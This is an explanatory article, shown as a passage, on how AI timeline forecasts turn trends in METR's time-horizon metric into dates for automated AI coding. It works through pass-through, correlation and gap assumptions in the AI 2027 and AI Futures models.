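# How AI timeline forecasts model the link between measured metrics and the events they predict

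## What do AI timeline models measure, and what do they forecast?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a level of ability that no AI has reached yet. To make one, forecasters have surveyed researchers, compared computer hardware with the human brain, and extended the revenue trends of AI companies. Another approach, prominent since 2025, extends the trend in something evaluators can measure today and finds the date when the trend crosses a chosen level.

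An AI timeline model uses the trend in a measured quantity, the *metric*, to forecast the date of an event, the *target*. The target might be the point at which an AI company could hand all of its programming to AI. Data exist for the metric but not for the target, so the forecaster has to assume how the two are related. That assumption is often built into the model's structure, where readers can easily miss it.

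### Time horizon

Many of these forecasts use the time horizon, a metric that METR, a research non-profit, introduced in March 2025. It measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR measures AI time horizons. METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR hired engineers to attempt the tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, it used an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts every task several times, and the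 scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

From these passes and fails METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the length of the task. The fit finds two numbers for each AI, $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ governs how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the task length at which the AI succeeds with any other probability $q$:

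$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% time horizon, the bracket is 1/4. METR estimates that $h$ is 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If we assume that $\beta$ is 0.6, the curve gives 98% success on one-minute tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours is far from reliable on 12-hour tasks.

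The horizon measures task difficulty, though it is often misread as how long an AI can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human baseline is someone with little context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, rather than an engineer who already knows the codebase. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on any single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

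Release dates play no part in the fit, as Nguyen and Fithian stress. Each AI gets its horizon from its own results, and the date comes in only when METR plots one against the other. The exponential growth in the plot is therefore an empirical finding that the method did not build in. In METR's original data the horizon of the best AIs doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, as METR (2026) recalls in its notes on the enlarged task suite. (Equal multiples are not equally hard, though. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.)

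### Where the measurement stands in late 2026

GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. In the figures Lee (2026) collects in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours.

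That interval is so wide because METR needs tasks an AI fails as well as tasks it solves to place it on the scale, and few tasks were hard enough for this AI to fail. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, after the 12-hour estimate, she thought this was far too low. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) does not take the 12 hours literally, since long tasks are scarce and many of their human completion times are guesses. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

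METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents new evaluations of abilities that matter for automating AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. AIs remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

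The growth rate of time horizons is easier to estimate precisely than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varying the treatment of human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons changed much more. A forecast needs both the growth rate and the level, because the level determines how many doublings remain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon spans more than three and a half doublings, or more than a year at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives.

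### The targets

AI 2027 is a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its target is the Superhuman Coder (SC), which *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines as an AI system that meets two conditions. A company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents of the system as it has human research engineers. Each agent would also complete the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

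The group's later model, the AI Futures Model, has a different target. It forecasts the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can fully automate an AI project's coding and replace its entire coding staff. This definition requires replacement rather than fixed thirtyfold multiples, so a date for one target does not automatically apply to the other.

Neither has arrived yet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working on their own, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks the figure was 35%, too low for the agents to replace the staff who do them. Success rates also varied by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

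Before the target is reached, companies can observe *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of human workers. If engineers with AI produce twice what they would produce alone, the uplift is 2, but the company still needs the engineers. AI progress speeds up by less than the uplift, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster.

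The best outside evidence on this is METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, which found that AI might be speeding up AI progress there by a factor of two, Newsroom America reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many people, including the AI Futures Project, changed their forecasts anyway. Still, partial automation does not show what time horizon full automation requires, and nobody will be able to check that number until some company achieves full automation.

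### From a trend to a date

A full forecast of this kind runs through a chain:

calendar time → effective compute → metric → threshold → target

*Effective compute is* training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company trains with four times as much compute, and its new software needs only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows twelvefold. This growth could slow if chips, money or energy run short, or speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

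More effective compute lengthens the time horizon, but the amount needed for each doubling may change. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that the skills behind very long projects, such as planning and splitting work into parts, apply to projects of almost any length. Going from a year to a hundred thousand years might then take less progress than going from a second to a day, although each step multiplies the horizon by roughly 100,000. That would make growth superexponential, with each doubling requiring less progress than the last. Simpler models omit effective compute and extrapolate the horizon directly over calendar time.

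The forecaster then chooses a threshold, or *horizon requirement*, which is the time horizon they take to correspond to the target. METR's original paper, which had the looser target of economically transformative AI, used one month of work (167 hours), partly because new employees begin to be productive at about that point. For human-level coding, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that nobody really knows the right threshold, and that forecasters who have to guess usually choose one in the range of months. A timeline model may then add time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract some because companies have better AI systems internally than they have released.

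With a constant doubling time $d$, a current horizon $h$ and a requirement $H$, the waiting time is

$$T = d \cdot \log_2(H/h)$$

Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months at seven months per doubling. If the requirement is a work-year of 2,000 hours, getting there from 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months at four months per doubling.

### Simulation and correlation

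Since nobody knows $H$ or the future value of $d$, forecasters give each input a probability distribution. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that cannot be negative and that people tend to misjudge by a factor, such as "three times too long". Forecasters usually state it as an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the value is below the interval and a 10% chance that it is above. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends. Jurkovic's interval for the horizon requirement of SC ran from 16 to 4,000 hours, or about eight doublings. His median was therefore √(16 × 4,000), about 253 hours or a month and a half of work.

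A *Monte Carlo simulation* turns such inputs into a forecast. The computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. If 30% of the runs reach the target before 2029, the model assigns that outcome a 30% probability.

The distribution of one input taken alone is its *marginal distribution*. The *joint distribution* covers all the inputs at once, including which values tend to occur together, and the marginals do not settle it. *Correlation* summarises the tendency in a number from −1 to 1: positive when high values of one quantity go with high values of the other, negative when they go with low values, and 0 when there is no such tendency. (Rank correlation is the same idea applied to the order of the values instead of their size.)

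Suppose that two obstacles stand between today's AI and the target, that AI must overcome them one after the other, and that each is equally likely to take 4 months or 20. Those are the marginals, and they stay fixed. Only the correlation between the two obstacles changes in this table:

| Correlation | Chance of 8 months in total | Chance of 24 months | Chance of 40 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
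| −1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The average is 24 months in every row, but the correlation matters to someone who cares about very early arrival. The probability of the 8-month outcome doubles when the correlation goes from 0 to 1, even if the forecaster's opinion about each obstacle stays the same.

### What "moving together" can mean

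Lifland and Jurkovic's model is much like this example. It adds up the months AI needs to cross a series of gaps between doing well on a benchmark and being an SC. It samples the sizes of the gaps with a positive correlation, because they reason that if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. This is dependence between the model's *input parameters*, which is different from dependence between metric and target, and a model can have a lot of one and little of the other.

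Dependence between *metric and target* concerns how news about the metric should change the forecast. In the formula for $T$, faster-than-expected growth in time horizons brings full automation of coding correspondingly sooner if $H$ stays fixed, because the target arrives when the horizon reaches $H$. This holds even if the simulation draws every input independently. The actual link may be weaker than the one in the formula. Companies can train AI most easily on tasks that a program can check, and horizons on those tasks could grow quickly while progress on the rest of an engineer's job lags behind. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review saw the central question in METR's update as how far progress on checkable work carries over to other work.

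A modeller can represent some of this looseness by correlating the inputs. In the arithmetic above, a scenario with seven-month doublings and a one-month requirement reached the target in about 27 months, while one with four-month doublings and a one-year requirement took about 30. If fast growth on the test suite tends to come with a higher requirement on that suite, much of the apparent speed-up cancels out.

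Two series can also correlate simply because both rise over time. Time horizons went up during 2026, and so did the success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks, so the correlation between the two will be close to 1. But any two quantities that climb steadily over the same period correlate strongly, whether or not they are connected, as the logarithm of the time horizon and the height of a growing child would. Better evidence of a link would be that the automation of real research work ran ahead of its trend in the same months that time horizons ran ahead of theirs.

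## If the metric is expected to rise faster, how far should the forecast move?

If a forecast assumes that an event requires a fixed time horizon, expecting AI to reach that horizon a year sooner moves the event's predicted date a year earlier. But how far the forecast should move depends on why the horizon is expected to rise faster. If companies are about to get much more computing power, AI should get better at most things sooner, including real engineering work. There is much less reason to expect anything else to happen sooner if the faster rise comes from how the scale behaves at very long task lengths.

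A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, raised this problem with the model, and one of its authors replied. The dispute is about the *pass-through*, the share of a shift in the metric's expected path that carries over to the target's expected path.

### The common-cause objection

The model's date for the Automated Coder (AC) depends heavily on whether time horizons grow superexponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, got a date of 2029 with superexponential growth and 2034 with plain exponential growth, keeping his other settings the same.

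The commenter thought the arguments for superexponential growth were generally correct. One is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth never gets to infinity. The other is that later doublings take less added effective compute. What the commenter disputed was the effect on the date. Both arguments concern how effective compute translates into time horizon. The AC depends on how effective compute translates into faster AI research, which is a separate relationship with the same cause:

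effective compute → time horizon

effective compute → research speed-up → AC

Bending the first curve upward does not change how much effective compute an AC needs. But the commenter expected some correlation between the two relationships, so they wanted to give the arguments less weight in the model but still include them.

They illustrated this with four levels of effective compute, X1 to X4, with AI at X1 today. If the time horizon grows exponentially with effective compute, it reaches some length Y at X4. If it grows superexponentially, it reaches Y at X2. Suppose a forecaster expected the AC at X4, around where the horizon would reach Y, and then learns that growth is superexponential. If the compute needed for the AC moves one for one with the compute needed to reach Y, the forecaster should now expect the AC at X2. If the two are unrelated, the estimate should stay at X4, and if there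 is some correlation, "maybe we say X3?"

If effective compute climbs one level a year, the three answers put the AC one, three and two years away.

News about effective compute itself moves the forecast directly, without relying on the correlation. If effective compute starts climbing two levels a year, anything that needs X4 arrives in a year and a half instead of three years. The commenter put both AI speeding up AI research and a slowdown in compute investment in this category, and had no objection to either moving the date.

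METR plots time horizons against calendar time, so it can be hard to tell whether a steep stretch reflects faster growth in effective compute or a larger gain in horizon from each unit of it. The AI Futures Model simulates the growth of effective compute, uses this to convert the trend over time into one over effective compute, and extends that trend to the horizon requirement. The settings for horizon growth therefore affect when the AC arrives only by changing how much effective compute it needs. In the discussion, one of the developers tested two changes to these settings. Making each doubling only 1% easier than the last put the AC in January 2040. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months instead put it in December 2039, and progress after the AC took equally long in both runs.

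### Pass-through and correlation

Let $M$ be the logarithm of the effective compute at which the metric reaches its threshold, and $T$ the logarithm of the effective compute that the target needs. (In the previous section $T$ was a waiting time.) Nobody knows either number, so the forecaster has a joint distribution for them, with means $\mu_M$ and $\mu_T$, standard deviations $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_T$, and correlation $\rho$. If that distribution is a two-dimensional bell curve, someone who learns that $M$ equals $m$ should expect

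$$E[T \mid M=m] = \mu_T + \rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_M}\,(m-\mu_M)$$

and the variance that remains is

$$\mathrm{Var}(T \mid M=m) = \sigma_T^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

The pass-through is the factor in front of the surprise $m-\mu_M$:

$$b = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_M} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

The coefficient $b$ is the slope of an ordinary regression of $T$ on $M$. Arguments rarely reveal $M$ exactly, but if an argument shifts the expected value of $M$ and bears on $T$ only through $M$, the expected value of $T$ shifts by $b$ times as much.

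We can apply this to the toy model by assuming the four levels are evenly spaced and numbering them 1 to 4. The forecaster starts with $\mu_M = \mu_T = 4$ and learns that $m = 2$, so the new estimate is $4 - 2b$. The table gives the result for several correlations and spreads. Its last column shows the remaining standard deviation of $T$ as a multiple of $\sigma_M$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | $\sigma_T/\sigma_M$ | Pass-through $b$ | New estimate for the AC | Remaining uncertainty |
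| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | X4 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | halfway from X3 to X4 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | X3 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | X2 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | X3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | X2 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 gives the commenter's X3 only if the forecaster is equally unsure about $M$ and $T$. If they are twice as unsure about $T$, the same correlation gives X2. A perfect correlation also gives X3 if they are half as unsure about $T$ as about $M$. The correlation determines how much of the uncertainty about $T$ goes away when $M$ becomes known, but how far the estimate moves also depends on how unsure the forecaster was about each.

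Forecasters have data on the metric and none on the target, so they will usually be less sure of $T$ than of $M$. In that case, even a moderate correlation can come with a pass-through close to 1. The commenter's rule that anything short of a one-to-one correlation calls for down-weighting is therefore too strict if "one-to-one" refers to the correlation itself, but right if it means a slope of 1.

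### Adding a gap

A modeller who doubts that the threshold really coincides with the target might add a gap between them:

$$T = M + G$$

The AI Futures Model has an optional gap of this kind, which the author who replied to the commenter pointed to. The gap is an amount of effective compute that AI still needs after it reaches the horizon requirement. It allows for the possibility that AIs with very long horizons can't yet replace a coding staff.

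But if $G$ is independent of $M$, the gap does nothing about the objection. The covariance of $M+G$ with $M$ is just the variance of $M$, so

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} = 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_M}{\sqrt{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_G^2}}$$

The correlation is 0.71 when the gap is as uncertain as the threshold and 0.32 when the gap is three times as uncertain, but the pass-through is 1 in both cases. If the average gap in the toy model is one level, the forecaster expects the AC at X5 before the news and at X3 after it. Both estimates are one level later than they would be without the gap, but the news still moves the forecast by two levels. A simulation can therefore appear cautious because it shows a weak correlation between metric and target, even though every argument about the shape of the horizon curve still has its full effect on the forecast date.

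For a gap that may depend on $M$, the pass-through is

$$b = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

It falls below 1 only if the covariance is negative, meaning the gap tends to grow when $M$ falls. The commenter's X3 requires the gap to grow by one level when the threshold comes two levels sooner, and staying at X4 requires it to grow by two levels.

The argument from infinite horizons is largely about definitions, and it is a case where the gap should grow. If an AI has a horizon of length $t$ when it matches professionals on all tasks up to that length, then an AI that beats them at everything has an infinite horizon, and the curve has to bend upward to get there. If the horizon is instead the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, some finite horizon may already be enough to match the best people, and the curve may never need to bend. Switching from the second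 definition to the first makes the curve steeper and raises the requirement, but it doesn't make any AI more capable. A forecaster who bends the curve but keeps the old requirement will therefore get an earlier date just from a change of scale.

Kokotajlo noticed something similar in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. After calculating the date for exponential growth, he was unsure whether he should have kept his other settings fixed, especially the horizon requirement, because changing the growth curve also changed what he took a horizon length to mean.

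Training on checkable tasks could also widen the gap. As companies get better at this training, $M$ falls, but the remaining distance to real engineering work may grow. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) pointed out that it would have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do to keep its tests from overestimating real-world performance by any amount.

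*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* makes a similar point with work trials. Employers use week-long trials to judge people for jobs that last years, which works because people who do well for a week usually do well for longer. AIs can pass many work trials but can do far fewer of the jobs. METR's day-long tasks look more like work trials than like a real day's work, so by the time an AI can do a week of real work, its measured horizon may already be several months. This weakens the argument that an AI able to do week-long projects could chain them into year-long ones. The chaining may well work, but it can't start until the AI can do a week of real work, which happens later than reaching a one-week horizon on the test suite.

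### How much the requirement would have to rise

Forecasters can apply the same adjustment to the horizon requirement instead of a gap. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a real revision on which to test this. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered his requirement for the 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

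The waiting-time formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. It has a constant doubling time, so it will not reproduce the dates of the AI Futures Model. Take a current 80% horizon of 1.2 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours:

| Doubling time | Requirement | Waiting time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 months | 3 work-years | 68 months |
| 4 months | 3 work-years | 49 months |
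| 4 months | 1 work-year | 43 months |
| 4 months | 15 work-years | 58 months |
| 4 months | 73 work-years | 68 months |

With the requirement fixed, the faster doubling time moves the forecast about 19 months earlier. The requirement would have to rise from 3 work-years to about 15 to halve that shift, and to 73 to eliminate it. These are big increases, but perhaps not absurd ones, since forecasters' estimates of the requirement differ by factors of a hundred or more.

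Kokotajlo instead lowered his requirement, which added to the effect of the faster doubling time. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because he was responding to how good the new AI seemed, and that is evidence about the target that need not come from the trend. AI Futures Project also cited the popularity of coding agents, with Claude Code earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. If fast growth on the test suite usually came with favorable surprises like these, the pass-through would be above 1. But one revision by one forecaster is very weak evidence of what usually happens.

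### The author's reply

The author who replied to the commenter was not sure he had understood the objection. His first point was that a very high time horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an AC, which is why the model uses the horizon to set the effective compute requirement.

How strong that evidence is depends on what a horizon measures. Kokotajlo prefers to say that an AI has a horizon of length X if an employer would do better to use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than X and a person for tasks much longer than X. An AI with an infinite horizon would then be better than people at coding tasks of any length, which is very nearly what an AC is, so the pass-through is close to 1 almost by definition. But METR's data come from a particular set of tasks, and nobody has measured horizons in Kokotajlo's sense. The commenter's worry about a loose link therefore still applies, but to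 the link between the measured horizon and Kokotajlo's.

The January note from METR gives reasons to think this link is quite loose. Doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix. To convert horizons into research speed-up, METR would need to know how long people spend prompting AIs, waiting for them, checking their output and writing code by hand. It is also unclear what very long horizons mean, because all of METR's tasks were self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none, and no task in the test suite would show which.

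A very high horizon is evidence of an AC, as the author maintained and the commenter mostly agreed. This means the two are positively correlated, but the slope of the relationship is still an open question.

The author also argued that extrapolating a different metric need not give a later date. He saw no reason why the AC would need more effective compute if the model had used research speed-up instead of time horizon. His quick guess was that it would need less, because people reported a much higher uplift from Claude Opus 4.5 than from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

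The commenter's conclusion that timelines should be slightly longer depends on where the forecast started. In the toy model, the forecaster expected the AC at X4 before hearing about the horizon, and a pass-through of 0.5 moved that to X3, one level later than the full adjustment to X2. If other evidence had already put the AC at X3, the same pass-through would have moved the estimate one level to X2, matching the full adjustment. If the starting point had been earlier still, partial pass-through would have produced an earlier date than the model's. The objection limits how far one kind of argument should move the forecast, but it does not establish where the forecast should have started.

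### Where else an estimate could come from

The toy model makes an assumption about why the forecaster expected the AC at X4. If the only reason was that they expected the horizon to reach Y then, and they still think Y is the right requirement, they should move their estimate all the way to X2 once they expect the horizon to reach Y at X2. They should move it less only if they know something about $T$ that didn't come from the horizon trend, or if the news about the trend gives them reason to doubt Y.

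Suppose they do have a separate estimate of $T$, with standard deviation $s$ and with errors unrelated to those of the horizon method. The horizon method gives $M$ plus the average gap, with standard deviation $\sigma_G$. If they weight each estimate by its precision, the pass-through is

$$b = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_G^2}$$

With no separate evidence, $s$ is very large and $b$ is close to 1. If both estimates are equally good, $b$ is 0.5, so a forecaster whose separate evidence points to X4 and whose horizon method now points to X2 ends up at X3. This gives the commenter's guess a justification that the correlation alone did not provide. Uncertainty about the gap has no effect on the pass-through by itself, but it lowers the pass-through when there is separate evidence. The two results are consistent because, given a separate estimate of $T$, a lower $M$ implies a larger gap.

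The author mentioned one possible source, comparisons with the amount of computation in the human brain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built another in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He was unhappy that the parameter for superexponential growth could by itself move the AC from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Model. His own model leaves out time horizons and makes the automated fraction of AI research, $f$, depend directly on effective compute $E$:

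$$f = \sigma\big(v(\ln E - \ln E_{hac})\big)$$

Here $E_{hac}$ is the effective compute of an AI that can automate half of the research tasks, and $v$ is how fast automation spreads as AI improves. Setting $f$ to 99% and solving for $\ln E$ gives

$$T = \ln E_{hac} + \frac{4.6}{v}$$

Kwa's model doesn't use time horizons, so an argument that horizons are superexponential has a pass-through of zero. Its median date for 99% automation is late 2032, but Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses. His range for $1/v$ is 1.5 to 4.2, which means that going from half automation to 99% takes between about a thousand and about 200 million times as much effective compute. Because this evidence is so imprecise, a forecaster who combined it with the horizon trend would still have reason to pass through a good part of any change in the trend. Kwa also suggests that time horizons could help to estimate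 $v$, perhaps with a correction for the difference between benchmarks and real work, which would restore some of the link between horizons and the forecast.

### The commenter's rejoinder

The objector restated the argument in a second comment, replacing effective compute with "general capabilities". A very high time horizon is evidence of high capabilities, which are evidence of a large research speed-up. Any argument for an earlier AC should therefore show either that capabilities will arrive sooner or that a given level of capabilities will speed up research more than people thought. The objector said the argument from infinite horizons shows neither.

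That seems right, because it changes the curve's shape by changing the scale. A forecaster who uses it to shorten a timeline also needs a reason to leave the requirement unchanged.

The argument that long tasks differ less in difficulty than short ones is harder to classify. The commenter thought it was mostly about the horizon too, but conceded that the last few abilities to arrive might give research a large boost. If general skills such as planning make the later doublings easy, they would presumably also help with an engineer's real projects, and $T$ would fall along with $M$. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* gives a reason to expect this in AI companies especially. The field moves so fast that few projects there can last much more than a year, and the work may be unusually easy to divide into smaller tasks. Growth could then be superexponential in AI research even if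 it isn't in most other work. The project lengths are the writer's guess, but companies could check them against their records.

The commenter did not know how to put any of this into the model. They still believed that time horizons grow superexponentially and that METR's trend is the best basis for dating the AC. A single correlation between $M$ and $T$ would not fully capture their view, because it would apply the same pass-through to the argument about definitions and the argument about planning skills.

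## How do published timeline models encode the link?

The pass-through in a timeline model usually follows from how modellers build the simulation, and they rarely choose it directly. They draw some quantities at random, correlate some of those draws, and calculate the remaining quantities with formulas.

### AI 2027: extending the time horizon

AI 2027 used two methods to date the Superhuman Coder (SC). The simpler one extends METR's trend until the 80% time horizon reaches a requirement. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 15-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and drew the other inputs from lognormal distributions. Lifland's were:

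| Input | Median | 80% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon requirement | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of internal AIs over released ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Another draw set the shape of the growth curve. Lifland assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer.

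Lifland and Jurkovic specify no correlation among these inputs. If the draws are independent, runs with fast doublings have the same average requirement as runs with slow ones. The model then cannot represent the possibility that companies get quick gains on test-like tasks while real engineering lags behind.

Lifland accounted for the difference between tests and real work by adjusting the time horizon he required for an SC. He first guessed that an SC needs a horizon of six months on real coding work, timed against the best engineers. He raised this to 10 years for METR's task suite because the suite leaves out some difficulties of real projects, such as poor feedback, and METR's human testers were often neither experts nor familiar with the code. On issues from METR's own repositories, such testers took 5 to 18 times as long. He saw one reason to set the requirement lower, which is that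 some of the suite's scoring is unrealistically strict.

This correction makes the SC date later and less certain. But as with the independent gap in the previous section, any news about the trend still has its full effect on that date.

The superexponential runs have an odd property. If the first doubling takes time $d$, all the doublings together take

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10d$$

so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, even before counting any help from AI in research. Raising an already high requirement then makes very little difference. The requirement does most of its work in the other runs, where the doublings don't get shorter.

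In the April 2025 version, the simulation picked the shape of the growth curve at the start of each run, regardless of the horizon. Lifland changed this in May, after feedback from Peter Johnson. The chance that growth has turned superexponential now starts lower and rises as the horizon gets longer. A quarter of the horizon-extension runs are superexponential from the start, and others become superexponential later. Lifland also added uncertainty about how quickly doubling times shorten.

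Making the shape depend on the horizon moved this method's median five months later. The full set of May changes moved it 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly because they improved how the method models diminishing returns to software research. Lifland warns that the estimates of the separate effects are accurate only to within a month or two.

The code's schedule of probabilities begins at the current horizon, so anyone who starts the simulation from a much shorter horizon has to extend the schedule themselves. Lifland thinks they should extend it, because the arguments for superexponential growth are weaker at short horizons.

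### AI 2027: benchmarks and gaps

The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would saturate it, which they defined as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could get in eight hours per task. They then added the time AI would need to go from saturation to an SC. Lifland gave this method much more weight than the first because it models the remaining obstacles one by one instead of combining them into a horizon requirement.

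The table gives median estimates of each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
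| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The model draws the first gap from a separate small simulation of horizon growth and the others from lognormal distributions. A footnote gives the correlation between gaps as 0.7, though Lifland and Jurkovic offer no data for that particular value. The model applies the correlation through a multivariate normal distribution, whose draws set the percentile of each gap. If one gap is at its 90th percentile in a run, another will typically be around its 82nd, compared with its 50th if the gaps were uncorrelated.

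The medians already include some of the dependence. For the feedback gap, Lifland began with 1 to 18 months for the loss of repeated scored attempts. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work is even harder to evaluate, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that had crossed the earlier gaps would have learned much of what it needed. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic likewise expected that reaching the earlier milestones would close about half of this gap.

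The FutureSearch forecasters thought AIs would probably have learned to plan well by the time they had crossed the earlier gaps, which would make the gap of working without feedback easier to cross. But if AIs had reached the earlier milestones without good planning, working without feedback might become the main bottleneck. Quick early progress would then mean a larger gap later, which a positive correlation cannot express. Lifland similarly worried that AIs might keep getting better at checkable tasks largely through trial and error.

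The published description of the model includes no correlation between when RE-Bench saturates and the size of the gaps after it. A month's delay in saturation therefore delays the SC's arrival by about a month. The delay is sometimes slightly longer because Lifland and Jurkovic halve the growth rate of compute from 2029 and slow the growth of the human research workforce from about 2028, so a run that saturates RE-Bench late crosses more of its gaps at the slower pace.

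The model also uses a formula for how much AI speeds up research. The speed-up grows exponentially with the share of the total gap that AI has crossed, from a modest factor at saturation to the factor for a finished SC, for which Lifland's median was 8.5. An AI halfway across a short gap therefore speeds up research by the same factor as an AI halfway across a very long one, although the second has improved far more since saturation.

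### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model went back to a single horizon trend, but it linked the trend to the date through effective compute. The trend and the horizon requirement together set the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder (AC), and users can add the optional gap to that amount.

The simulation then fits a curve for the fraction of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to match the estimate of today's uplift and reach 100% at the AC. Another formula converts the automated fraction into coding labour. That labour speeds up research, which raises effective compute.

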